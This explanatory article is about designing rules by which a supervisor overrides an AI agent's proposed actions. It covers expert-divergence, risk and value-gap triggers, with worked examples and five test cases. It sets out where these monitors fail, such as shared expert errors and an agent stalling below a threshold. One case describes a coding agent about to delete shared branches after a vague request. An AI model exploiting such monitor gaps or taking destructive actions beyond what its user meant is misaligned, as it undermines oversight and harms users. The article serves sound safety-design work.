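# How to design the rule that decides when a supervisor overrides an AI's action

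## The parts of an override rule, and five test cases

An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as steering a car, moving a robot arm or running commands on someone's computer. In many set-ups, a supervisor can override the agent by stopping an action it has proposed or substituting a different one. The supervisor may be a person or another program. The trigger rule determines when an override happens. In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person block disastrous moves by an agent that was learning Atari games, and then trained a program to do the blocking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks risky commands before they run. New sessions on several Anthropic subscriptions have started in this mode by default since August 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*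 (2026).

At each step, the agent observes its situation and proposes an action. Before the action takes effect, the rule computes a number, called the signal, from the situation and the proposal, and compares it with a threshold. The action goes ahead unchanged unless the signal crosses the threshold. If it does, the rule replaces the action with a fallback, which is an expert's action, a stop, a refusal, or a question to a human. The agent then observes the resulting situation and proposes its next action.

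Four signals recur in override rules, both in research and in products. The first is how far the agent's action is from an expert's, where the expert is a human or trained reference policy that may or may not be the supervisor. The others are the action's estimated long-run value, the agent's uncertainty, and a trained classifier's estimate of how dangerous the action is.

When the aim is safety, control engineers call the whole arrangement a safety filter. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) defines it as a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that replaces the proposed action with the fallback. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply this definition to agents built on language models. They object that existing guardrails for such agents typically supply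 only the monitor, which flags an action so that the agent refuses to act. But refusal is also a fallback, and sometimes a bad one. If an agent is driving a car towards an obstacle at high speed, doing nothing causes a crash. Delay can also make a check unreliable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes robots whose proposed movements carry an expiry time, after which the system withholds them unless it has checked them again.

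### Values, with a worked example

Some signals need a measure of how good an action is in the long run. The notation comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The situation at a given step is the state, $s$. A policy, $\pi$, gives the probability of choosing each action $a$ in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

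$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return if the agent follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward, so it is the average of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over actions, weighted by their probabilities under $\pi$.

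A cart carries a parcel through a warehouse. Delivery earns 10 points, nothing else changes the score, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. At a junction the cart can enter a long aisle, which always leads to delivery in four steps, or a short aisle, which leads to delivery in two steps unless a spill blocks it, as happens half the time. The cart never reverses out under its policy, so if it is blocked it stays put and earns nothing. The long aisle has a $Q$ of $0.9^4 \times 10$, or about 6.56. The short aisle has a $Q$ of $0.5 \times 0.9^2 \times 10$, or 4.05. If the policy picks the short aisle one time in four, $V$ at the junction is about 5.93.

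The advantage of an action is its $Q$ minus $V$, or how much better or worse it is than what the reference policy would do on average. The short aisle has an advantage of −1.88, so a rule that overrides any action with an advantage below −1 would keep the cart out of it.

If the cart instead has a policy that can reverse out of a spill and still deliver six steps after the junction, the short aisle is worth about 6.71, slightly more than the long one. The same rule with the same threshold then allows the cart to enter, even though the proposed action is unchanged. An action's value depends on the policy that takes over afterwards, so anyone who bases a rule on values has to specify whose policy that is.

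### Four outcomes

An action is either dangerous or fine, and the rule either overrides it or lets it pass.

| | Rule overrides | Rule lets the action pass |
|---|---|---|
| Action is dangerous | Correct override | Missed danger |
| Action is fine | False alarm | Correct pass |

The false-positive rate is the share of safe actions that the rule overrides, and the false-negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that it lets through. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. The rule overrides 8 of the dangerous actions and 20 of the 990 safe ones. The false-negative rate is 20% and the false-positive rate is about 2%, but 20 of the 28 overrides are false alarms because safe actions are so much more common than dangerous ones.

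Published rates do not always measure the same thing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives rates for single actions. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), on monitors for robots, gives rates for whole attempts at a task. The monitor fires the first time its score exceeds the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the probability that it fires at any point in an attempt that succeeds. A monitor that checks a robot hundreds of times per attempt has hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm, so its rate per attempt can be far higher than its rate per check.

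The table is also hard to fill in from real logs. Once a rule has stopped an action, nobody sees what the action would have done, so a correct override can look like a false alarm. Even a correct override can lead to a bad outcome, because the fallback may itself do harm.

### Who does the watching

When the supervisor is human, the designer has to decide who or what watches for problems. Under a supervisor-gated rule ("human-gated" in robotics papers), the person watches throughout and steps in at will, while under an agent-gated rule ("robot-gated"), an automatic check monitors the AI and calls the person. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) favours the agent-gated kind because constant watching wears people out and becomes impractical when a few people look after many robots.

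In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) write the watching human's criterion as a function of the state, the agent's action and the action the human would take. An automatic check that decides whether to call the human has only the state and the agent's action. It has to predict whether the human would object without knowing what the human would have done, because finding that out would mean calling the human. Once the human has taken over, both actions are available, and Cai and colleagues use them in the hand-back rule. The agent regains control when the squared distance between its proposed action and the human's falls to a set level or below.

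The problem with supervisor-gated rules is that nobody has written them down. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar et al., 2026) tried to infer the rule from people's behaviour. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, which yielded 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. *Q-OIL* trained reference value functions for the tasks and used them to compare the moments when people took over with the moments when they did not. The quality of the agent's current action, measured as the ratio of its value to that of the best action, was nearly identical in both groups. The difference was in recent progress, as people tended to take over after $V$ had flattened or fallen over the preceding steps.

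The finding comes from only eight people in a simulator, but it counts against a common way of simulating supervisors, in which the simulated person reacts to each bad action separately. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that reacts to stalled progress instead, and six learning algorithms ranked in the same order in trials with it as in trials with real people.

In Claude Code, users can interrupt the agent, and the agent can stop itself to ask questions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with around ten sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that the agent's stops may not come at the right moments.

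If the supervisor is a program, the distinction matters less, since a program can check every step without getting tired. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *UniIntervene++*, trained a program to supervise a robot arm that was still learning. At intervals, the program either leaves the arm's policy in charge, steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration, or runs a scripted plan. A human can still take over as a backstop. Across five tasks, the human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% for a method in which an operator supplied the corrections.

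### Three purposes

People override agents for different reasons, and a rule that suits one purpose can suit another badly.

The most obvious purpose of an override rule is to prevent harm. Saunders and colleagues distinguish sub-optimal actions from catastrophic ones, which the overseer never accepts, even at the start of training. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go slowly but must not hit a pedestrian. A rule with this purpose should therefore tolerate many sub-optimal actions. Control theory offers an ideal version, which Pandya and colleagues call the least-restrictive filter. It intervenes only when the agent's next step would make safety unachievable.

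Another purpose is to collect corrections for training. An agent that learns by imitation copies recorded human actions, and takeovers provide recordings from the situations the agent gets itself into. Even a harmless mistake may therefore be worth an override if the agent can learn from the correction. *RaC* (2025) sets out a strict routine for robot operators. The operator returns the robot to a familiar position and demonstrates the part of the task that went wrong. The episode then ends, with the rest of the task undone. If it continued, the later stages would start from positions that the agent and the human had reached jointly, and recordings from there would take time to make and teach the agent little.

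That routine would be useless for rescuing a failing task, where the aim is to finish the task and the relevant danger is failure, whether or not anyone would be harmed. The same takeovers can sometimes serve both aims. In *Mulligan* (2026), an operator stood by in every training episode on three real robot tasks and could take over when the robot's policy failed. The human and robot together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, and the recordings later improved the policy.

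Harm prevention is harder to combine with the rest, mainly because of timing. Participants in the *Q-OIL* study tended to wait until progress had stalled before intervening. Waiting that long may be sensible for rescuing a task, but it is too late to prevent a harm that takes a single step.

### Five test cases

Trigger rules are easiest to tell apart when they are applied to the same situations. Each of these five cases specifies the facts, including some that could not be observed when the rule was applied.

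In Case A, the agent is driving behind a slow vehicle and proposes to overtake, but the expert is more cautious and would stay behind. Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023) use this scene in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations* to discuss experts who are competent but not the best possible. Case A also assumes that the road is clear and that the car would pass safely and arrive sooner.

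In case B, a robot has picked up a ring and must thread it over a peg. This is the simulated task in *ThriftyDAgger*, where Hoque and colleagues gave the robot 30 human demonstrations before it began. The robot has therefore seen this step many times, and nothing about the present attempt is unusual. But the step requires precision, and the proposed movement is slightly off, which is enough to wedge the ring against the side of the peg. Hoque and colleagues call such steps bottlenecks and give moving a fork towards someone's mouth as another example.

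Case C reverses this, with an unfamiliar situation and nothing at stake. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, imagine a drone that enters surroundings with unfamiliar colours and lighting, neither of which affects how it flies. Case C adds that the drone is in an empty, padded hall, where no flight path ends in damage. The camera images look like nothing in the drone's training data. The case depends on the distinction that Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) draw in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* between whether an input is unusual and whether the system's output is wrong.

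In case D, it is too late to avoid a crash. A small fixed-wing aircraft has flown into a valley that is too steep to climb out of and too narrow to turn round in, and it has only seconds left. The agent proposes to fly straight on and the fallback would be a climbing turn, but both end in the hillside. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses the term "inevitable collision state" for a position from which every path the aircraft can fly eventually leads to a collision.

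Medicine has a counterpart called a dead-end, a state from which a bad outcome is certain, whatever treatment comes next. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) use this definition in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, which analyses intensive-care records of patients with sepsis. A dead-end can last for many steps, and someone still has to choose an action at each one. Milder versions occur in ordinary robot work. Annotators sorted 37 failed episodes for *Learning from Failure* (2026) and classed 8 as unrecoverable, meaning the robot could no longer complete the task.

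These definitions depend on whether any course of action could still help. A real system can use only its agent and its fallback, so for that system case D begins earlier, when neither can avert the harm, even if a better pilot could.

Case E is a software example that Anthropic adapted from its internal log of incidents. Programmers keep parallel versions of their code, called branches. Some exist only on one person's machine, while others sit on a shared server where colleagues rely on them. A user asks a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent lists the branches on the server, selects some by matching a pattern in their names, and is about to delete them. Programmers use the delete command all the time, and the agent has the access rights to run it. But the request was vague, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine, whereas the command will delete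 the shared ones.

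## Overriding when the agent differs from an expert

The most direct trigger rule compares the agent's proposed action with what an expert would do in the same state, and overrides the agent when the two differ too much. The designer does not have to define danger or write a reward function, because the expert's behaviour replaces both. However, the rule treats every departure from the expert as a mistake.

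### Distance and probability

One form of the rule measures distance. If the agent proposes action $a$ and the expert would take $a_E$, the rule overrides when

$$\lVert a - a_E \rVert^2 > \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold. For a single number, such as a steering angle, the left-hand side is just the squared difference. If the actions are discrete, such as turning left or opening a door, the rule overrides whenever the two are not identical.

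The other form uses the probability that the expert would take the agent's action. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, override the agent when

$$\pi_E(a \mid s) < \eta,$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $\eta$ is the threshold. The fallback is an action drawn from the expert's policy. *HAIM-DRL* (2024), which concerns driving agents with a human supervisor, defines both forms and treats distance as the straightforward choice for driving.

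The two forms can give opposite answers. Suppose a traffic cone stands in the middle of the lane, and steering runs from −1 (hard left) to 1 (hard right). The expert swerves left 48% of the time, swerves right 48% of the time and drives straight by mistake the remaining 4%, so the expert's average steering is 0. The table shows the results of a distance rule that uses this average, with $\tau = 0.01$, and a probability rule with $\eta = 0.05$.

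| Agent proposes | Squared distance from average | Distance rule | Expert's probability | Probability rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerve left (−0.4) | 0.16 | Override | 0.48 | Pass |
| Drive straight on (0) | 0 | Pass | 0.04 | Override |
| Swerve right (0.4) | 0.16 | Override | 0.48 | Pass |

The distance rule blocks both good swerves and lets the car hit the cone. Comparing the agent's action with a single expert action instead of the average only partly helps. When the expert happens to go left, an agent that swerves right is at a squared distance of 0.64, and the rule needlessly overrides it. *EnsembleDAgger* (2018) compares average actions, so it assumes that the expert is mostly unimodal, meaning that its actions cluster around one choice in each situation.

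Peng and colleagues prove a limit on how much can go wrong while the probability rule guards a learning agent. Suppose that in every state the expert's own chance of an unsafe action is at most $\epsilon$. Then the expected number of unsafe actions, with later ones counting for less, is at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K_\eta\right),$$

where $K_\eta$ measures how wide a range of actions the rule allows in its most permissive state. The rule passes only actions that the expert would take fairly often, and the expert seldom takes unsafe ones, so few unsafe actions can get through. A higher $\eta$ tightens the limit.

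The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $K_\eta = 1$, the limit on failures is 11, compared with 0.1 for the expert acting alone. The proof therefore permits 110 times as many failures when the agent proposes the actions.

The rule did much better in practice. Peng and colleagues tested it in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with another trained program as the expert. Collisions during training fell almost to zero, below the expert's own rate. The agent then drove without a guard on 50 unfamiliar scenes and reached its destination 85% of the time, against 86% for the expert. An agent trained with a hand-written rule, which stepped in if the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road, succeeded 57% of the time. Comparing the agent with an expert avoids the difficult task of listing every dangerous situation by hand.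 Performance declined as the threshold $\eta$ rose above 0.05, because a stricter threshold gave the agent less freedom to explore.

### Predicting the disagreement

Both forms require knowing what the expert would do at every step. This information is easy to get when the expert is a program in a simulator. When the expert is human, an automatic check doesn't have it until it calls the person, and even then nobody can state a probability for every possible steering angle. When Peng and colleagues tried their method with a person, that person decided when to take over without using the formula, and did so by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel.

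Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed predicting the disagreement instead. Their method, SafeDAgger, extends DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert gives the correct action for every state the agent visits. SafeDAgger adds a small network, the safety policy, trained on states where the expert's action is known. The safety policy uses the internal activations of the agent's network to estimate, without consulting the expert, whether the agent's action would fall within the threshold distance of the expert's.

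Zhang and Cho ran the test in a car-racing simulator. The agent had only camera images, while the expert was a hand-written controller that had the positions of the other cars. They set the threshold at a squared steering difference of 0.0025, which is a gap of 0.05 on the steering scale of −1 to 1. This threshold classed 77.7% of the initial training examples as safe. An agent with only basic imitation training drove the test tracks perfectly when the safety policy could hand control to the expert. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty tracks and 10.81% in traffic. Both shares fell as the agent trained further on the states that the safety policy had flagged.

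Zhang and Cho also trained a version to predict disagreement one second ahead, with similar results. A human driver would need some warning like this to take the wheel.

The distance measure covers steering but not braking, so an agent that stays perfectly in lane but fails to brake behind a stopped car has a distance of zero. The safety policy's training labels therefore never marked a failure to brake as an error. The policy could still learn to flag traffic if the agent tended to steer badly there, and sample images suggest that it did flag frames with other cars or sharp bends.

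### The Adaptive Intervention Mechanism

Cai and colleagues developed the idea into the Adaptive Intervention Mechanism (AIM), which scores the specific action the agent proposes and also takes future steps into account.

Training begins with the expert watching two complete attempts at the task and correcting the agent along the way. The recordings train a network, $Q(s,a)$, which has the form of a value function but estimates disagreement instead of reward. In each state where the expert acted, the expert's action gets the label −1. The agent's current policy then proposes an action for the same state. If that action is further from the expert's than a set squared distance $\epsilon$, it gets the label +1, and otherwise it gets no label. In the formula for the training error, $f$ is 1 when the two actions diverge and 0 when they do not:

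$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a_E)+1\big)^2 + f\,\big(Q(s,a)-1\big)^2\right]$$

Cai and colleagues set $\epsilon$ here to the average squared distance between the agent's and the expert's actions in the recorded states. It is unrelated to the expert's failure rate.

These labels cover only states in which the expert has acted. To reach the others, AIM adds a temporal-difference term, a standard device in reinforcement learning that adjusts the estimate for one step towards the estimate for the next:

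$$\mathbb{E}\left[\big(Q(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big)^2\right]$$

Here $s'$ is the state that follows $s$, and the data include steps that the agent took alone. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a +1 in one state moves the score of the state one step before it towards 0.99, and the score of the state ten steps before it towards about 0.90. The network can therefore signal that help is needed before the agent reaches the state where it would go wrong.

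From then on the agent drives, and AIM calls the expert when the score of the proposed action exceeds a threshold, set as a quantile of the scores on the agent's own data. The expert's corrections are added to the training data for both the agent and the network. Since the +1 labels depend on what the agent would do now, they disappear as the agent learns to match the expert, and the scores fall towards −1.

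Cai and colleagues illustrate the effect on a simple road with traffic cones and a roadblock. After 2,000 training steps, the agent called the expert only near the cones and the roadblock. After 3,000 steps it no longer called the expert at the roadblock, and after 4,000 it did not call at all. An agent trained with ThriftyDAgger, one of several baselines that use the agent's uncertainty, was still calling the expert near the cones after 4,000 steps.

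In the main tests, Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps in which the expert had to watch or act. They trained each method five times from different random seeds and tested the best version from each run without an expert. In MetaDrive, AIM's agents reached their destination in 82% of attempts, close to the expert's 84%. The other interactive methods scored between 58% and 62%. In MiniGrid, where the agent must navigate a series of rooms and open the doors between them, AIM scored 63%, the other interactive methods 20% to 42%, and the expert 78%.

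The comparison is less fair to the two supervisor-gated methods, because every step counted against their budget even when the expert only watched. In MetaDrive, their agents had 2,000 steps of experience, including 400 expert actions for one method and 900 for the other. AIM's agents had 7,700 steps, including 1,900 expert actions. Whether AIM did better depends on whether watching is as much of a burden on the expert as driving.

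The agent-gated baselines received as many expert actions as AIM or slightly more, but scored only 58% and 60%. Over the whole run, the expert controlled 24% of AIM's steps and 21% of ThriftyDAgger's. AIM's advantage seems to come from calling the expert at better moments, and most of it depends on the look-ahead, since AIM scored only 57% without the temporal-difference term.

The experiments used neural networks as experts and had no human participants. During the first two attempts, the experts intervened exactly when the squared distance between the agent's action and their own exceeded the limit, which is the rule AIM assumes when it assigns its labels. The experiments show that AIM can learn to anticipate a supervisor who follows that rule, but the people Teegavarapu and colleagues studied reacted to stalled progress.

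### A teacher model that takes over

A version of the rule from 2026 applies to training language models. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DTDD*, have a small model, the agent, write answers while a stronger "teacher" model serves as the expert. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. At every position, DTDD compares the probabilities that the two models give to the agent's likeliest candidates:

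$$\delta_t = \sum_{v} \bar{p}_t(v)\,\big|\log p_t(v) - \log q_t(v)\big|$$

The agent's probability for candidate $v$ is $p_t(v)$, the expert's is $q_t(v)$, and $\bar{p}_t$ is the agent's probability rescaled to sum to 1 over the candidates considered. DTDD averages $\delta_t$ over each segment of, for example, 256 tokens. At the first segment whose average exceeds the threshold, the system discards the agent's text from the start of that segment onward, and the expert writes the rest. For reasoning tasks, this replacement happens only during training, after the agent has finished its answer.

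As with AIM, takeovers became rarer as the agent became more like the expert. In one run with a fixed threshold, the share of answers with a takeover fell from 88.3% to below 5% by the 87th training update and reached zero by the 150th.

He and colleagues also checked how early the signal responds to training instability. With a limit of about 18,000 tokens per answer, ordinary training without takeovers became unstable after about 200 updates, when the gradient, which determines how much each update changes the model, spiked. They calculated the signal throughout such a run without letting the expert take over. The agent's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens, left its previous range at update 192. The share of answers that would have triggered a takeover stayed at 8–10% until update 198 and rose to 25% at update 201. The gradient spike began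 at update 204.

The divergence signal gave about three updates' warning, and entropy gave about twelve. Entropy is also easier to compute, because it does not require the expert. These figures come from a single run in which instability developed over many training updates, so we can't tell from them which signal would respond first within one drive or one coding task.

### Is difference evidence of error?

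The argument for all these rules is that the expert usually acts well, so an action the expert would not take is probably worse. This holds only if the expert is good and the task has few acceptable actions. When many actions are acceptable, the agent can differ from the expert and still be right.

Language models offer a way to count harmless differences. *R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) checked 7.6 million tokens written by a large model to see whether a much smaller one would have chosen the same token at each position. The small model chose differently 10.8% of the time. For each difference, the large model continued the sentence from both versions, and another model judged whether the meaning, logic or conclusion had changed. It found such a change for 4.9% of all tokens. The remaining 54% of the differences were harmless variations such as "let us" for "let's". The harmless share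 was similar across subjects, at 58% in mathematics, 54% in programming and 52% in question answering.

Overriding at every difference would therefore have produced more false alarms than useful corrections. The true proportion of false alarms may be even higher, because a sentence can take a different direction from the large model's without being wrong.

Fu and colleagues used the judgements to train a small network that predicts which tokens will change the meaning, and called on the large model only for those. The design resembles SafeDAgger's, but its labels record whether a difference had consequences instead of how large it was. The small model's accuracy rose 4.6-fold, with the large model supplying 12.9% of the tokens. Averaging over segments, as DTDD does, is a cruder way to discount harmless differences. Agents that learned from the expert's text by the same method reached 20.8%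 accuracy on mathematics problems when takeovers depended on segment averages and 16.8% when they depended on jumps at single tokens. The amount of text the expert wrote also varied, so averaging may not account for the whole gap.

Different robot actions can be equally good, just as "let us" and "let's" are interchangeable in text. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 steps of human correction with what their agents did in the same states at the end of training. The trained agents often preferred other actions, which the reference value functions rated at least as highly. They attribute the difference to multiple valid solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right, because the agents and the people both succeeded about 70–80% of the time. AIM would label a sound grasp from the left +1 if the human preferred the right.

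The requirement for a good expert is just as easy to violate. *HAIM-DRL* explicitly assumes that a human expert who has taken over seldom acts unsafely, and that the human seldom fails to take over when the agent's action is unsafe. The second assumption requires attention as well as skill. When Peng and colleagues repeated their driving experiment with experts that succeeded only 60% and 30% of the time, training became more dangerous and the resulting agents performed worse. Xue and colleagues found much the same when they compared this kind of rule with one based on values.

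He et al. report a case in which the expert was worse than the agent. The task was WebShop, a simulated online shop, with a different product catalogue from the one the expert had trained on. The expert succeeded in 18.69% of attempts. An agent that learned without takeovers succeeded in 21.21%, and one that learned with them succeeded in 11.62%. Across 23 comparisons on various tasks, they found that takeovers mostly helped where the expert was still well ahead of an agent trained without them, with four exceptions.

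A poor expert also causes missed dangers. If the expert and the agent would make the same mistake, the distance between them is zero and the rule does not trigger an override. This becomes more likely as training goes on, because an agent that learns by copying the expert also picks up the expert's errors. A falling rate of requests under AIM or DTDD shows that the agent has come to resemble the expert, which is reassuring only to the extent that the expert is good.

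### The five cases

In case A, the rule raises a false alarm. The agent wants to overtake, the cautious expert would stay behind, and the rule enforces the expert's choice. Xue and colleagues point out that this happens every time, so the car never overtakes. The probability form can allow overtaking if the expert sometimes does it. With $\eta$ at 0.05, the agent can overtake if the expert would do so one time in ten.

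Case B, the ring and the peg, suits the rule best because the task requires precision and a competent expert would place the ring correctly. But the error is small. If the proposed movement is off by 0.03, the squared distance is 0.0009, below Zhang and Cho's threshold of 0.0025, so the rule would allow the movement. A threshold low enough to catch this error would also interrupt the robot over trivial differences while it moves through open space.

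The probability form can adapt to the difference. Suppose the expert's movements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 near the peg and 0.1 in open space. For continuous actions, $\pi_E$ is a probability density, which can exceed 1. An error of 0.03 has a density of about 0.4 near the peg and 3.8 in open space, so with a threshold of 1 the supervisor overrides the error only near the peg, where it matters. This requires knowing the expert's density, which is unknown for a human expert.

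In case C, the outcome depends on how the agent reacts to the strange colours in the padded hall. If it flies as usual, it agrees with the expert and the rule correctly doesn't override it. If the images confuse it, its actions differ from the expert's and the rule overrides it, although no flight path can do any damage. A learned predictor such as SafeDAgger's may also predict disagreement where there is none, or miss it where it exists, because it has never seen such images either.

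The rule doesn't help in the last seconds of case D. If the expert would attempt the climbing turn, the two actions differ and the rule overrides the agent, but the aircraft crashes anyway. If the expert would also fly straight on, the signal is zero. Neither result shows that the situation is hopeless. Comparing actions earlier, at the mouth of the valley, could have saved the aircraft, because a good expert would have turned away there. AIM's temporal-difference term is meant to signal the danger even earlier.

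In case E, whether the rule overrides the deletion depends on who the expert is. A careful programmer would ask which branches the user meant, so deleting the shared ones would clearly differ from what the expert would do. In practice the expert is more likely to be another language model, since no programmer can follow along with every command. If that model interprets "clean up old branches" the same way as the agent, both propose the deletion and the rule allows it. Comparing the text of the commands would also cause needless overrides, because two commands can look different and do the same thing. A workable rule would have to compare what the commands do, including whether the branches they delete are on the user's machine or on the shared server.

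## Overriding when the estimated value is low

A trigger rule can use an action's estimated outcome instead of comparing the action with an expert's. The agent can then do things the expert would never do, as long as the estimated outcome is acceptable.

Researchers have set the standard for "acceptable" in three ways, which are easy to confuse because each uses a function called $Q$. A risk limit blocks any action whose estimated chance of failure is above a fixed level. A value-gap rule overrides the agent when the expert's expected return from the same state is much higher than the agent's. An advantage rule blocks an action only if it is much more dangerous than handing control to the fallback immediately.

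### A fixed limit on risk

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a network called a safety critic to estimate the probability that a robot will eventually fail, for example by falling over or dropping an object. Let $c(s)$ be 1 if the state $s$ is a failure, which ends the attempt, and 0 otherwise. The estimate should satisfy

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = c(s) + \big(1-c(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}(s',a')\big],$$

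where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action. A high value is bad here, and the rule overrides when

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) > \epsilon_{\text{risk}}.$$

If the discount factor $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, the estimate is the plain probability of failure. A lower factor makes distant failures count for less, which can hide them. With a factor of 0.9, a crash that is certain to happen in 30 steps has an estimated risk of only 0.04. A rule with a limit of 0.1 would let the agent carry on until the crash was 21 steps away.

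The estimate also depends on the policy that chooses the later actions. If the critic learns from an untrained agent's reckless behaviour, even a careful step looks dangerous, because reckless steps followed it in the data. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on attempts in which it was already filtering the agent's actions. Their rule discards any proposed action whose estimated risk is above the limit and draws another from the agent's own policy, rather than using a separate fallback.

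*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) added a second, fallback policy that learns to lower the estimated risk. Both the critic and this recovery policy start from recordings of failures that the researchers staged, for instance by steering the robot towards the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, where a robot arm had to pull a block out of a group without toppling the others, 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results, although the main tests used 20,000.

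Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations during training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method across six simulated tasks. It scored 3 times higher on a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, with three training runs per method.

In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The trigger had detected the danger, but the recovery policy failed to prevent the harm. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, since the same trigger could call a human instead. That would help only if the call came early enough, and the finding doesn't show whether the recovery policy was too weak or took over too late.

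Risk limits are still in use. *WAtcher* (2026) applies one to robot arms that plan several movements at a time. Its training data contain 25,434 short windows of robot activity, 7,392 of them risky. A window counts as risky if something harmful happened in it, such as an unintended collision with the table, even if the robot completed the task.

### The gap between the expert and the agent

A risk limit ignores how well the task is going. Xue and colleagues proposed a rule that takes this into account, as part of a method called Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C). It overrides when

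$$V^{\pi_E}(s) - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[Q^{\pi_E}(s,a)\big] > \epsilon.$$

The first term is the expected return if the expert acts from now on. The second is the expected return if the agent chooses the next action and the expert acts after that. The second term averages over the actions the agent might choose, so the signal depends on the agent's policy in that state, not on the particular action it has chosen.

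To apply the rule to case A, suppose that arriving earns 20 points, nothing else counts, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Staying behind the slow vehicle carries no risk of a crash, and the expert would arrive in 60 steps, so $V^{\pi_E}$ is about 10.94. The agent is certain to pull out. The value of pulling out depends on what the expert would do next, so the table shows two versions of case A, along with a dangerous variant for comparison.

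| After the agent pulls out | $Q^{\pi_E}$ | Value gap | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, expert completes the pass and arrives in 45 steps | 12.72 | −1.78 | 0 |
| Clear road, expert drops back and arrives in 62 steps | 10.73 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Oncoming car, a crash half the time, otherwise arrival in 45 steps | 6.36 | 4.58 | 0.5 |

Xue and colleagues used a threshold of 1.2 in their driving tests. With that threshold, the rule allows the agent to pull out in both versions of case A and overrides it when a car is coming. A risk limit of 0.1 gives the same results. So does an advantage rule, because the extra risk compared with staying behind is also 0 in both versions of case A and 0.5 when a car is coming.

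In the second row, the agent can overtake even if the expert never would. The expert's reluctance makes the first step slightly wasteful, but the loss is below the threshold, so the agent stays in control and can continue on the next step.

The drawback of this tolerance is that an agent can stand still forever without reaching the threshold. If it stops in the road for one step, the expert would arrive one step later, so the value falls from 10.94 to 10.83, a gap of 0.11. The gap is the same each time the agent stops again, although it will lose the whole 10.94 if it never moves.

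### How much return can the rule lose?

Xue and colleagues prove a limit on such losses. On steps when the expert is in control, the expected loss compared with the expert is zero. On the other steps it is at most $\epsilon$, or the rule would have overridden the agent. Let $\beta$ be the share of steps that the rule overrides, with later steps counting for less. Adding up the losses gives

$$J(\text{mixture}) \ge J(\text{expert}) - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

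where $J$ is the expected return from the start and the mixture is the agent and expert sharing control. (Xue and colleagues define $\beta$ slightly differently, weighting each step by how much the two policies differ.) With $\epsilon = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the mixture can lose at most $0.8 \times 0.5 / 0.01 = 40$ points. A version in the paper's appendix leaves out $1-\beta$ and gives 50.

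For a divergence rule, they prove that the mixture's return differs from the expert's by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,(1-\beta)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{H-\kappa}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $H$ measures how varied the expert's actions are, and $\kappa$ is the rule's threshold on a log-probability. The important difference between the two limits is that only the divergence rule's limit squares $1/(1-\gamma)$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the limit for the value-gap rule by 10 and the limit for the divergence rule by 100.

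The square appears because the distance between two actions doesn't measure their consequences. The proof therefore has to allow for an unusual action leading to worse and worse states, each with the largest possible loss. A value gap already includes the later losses an action causes, so the proof only has to add up one gap per step.

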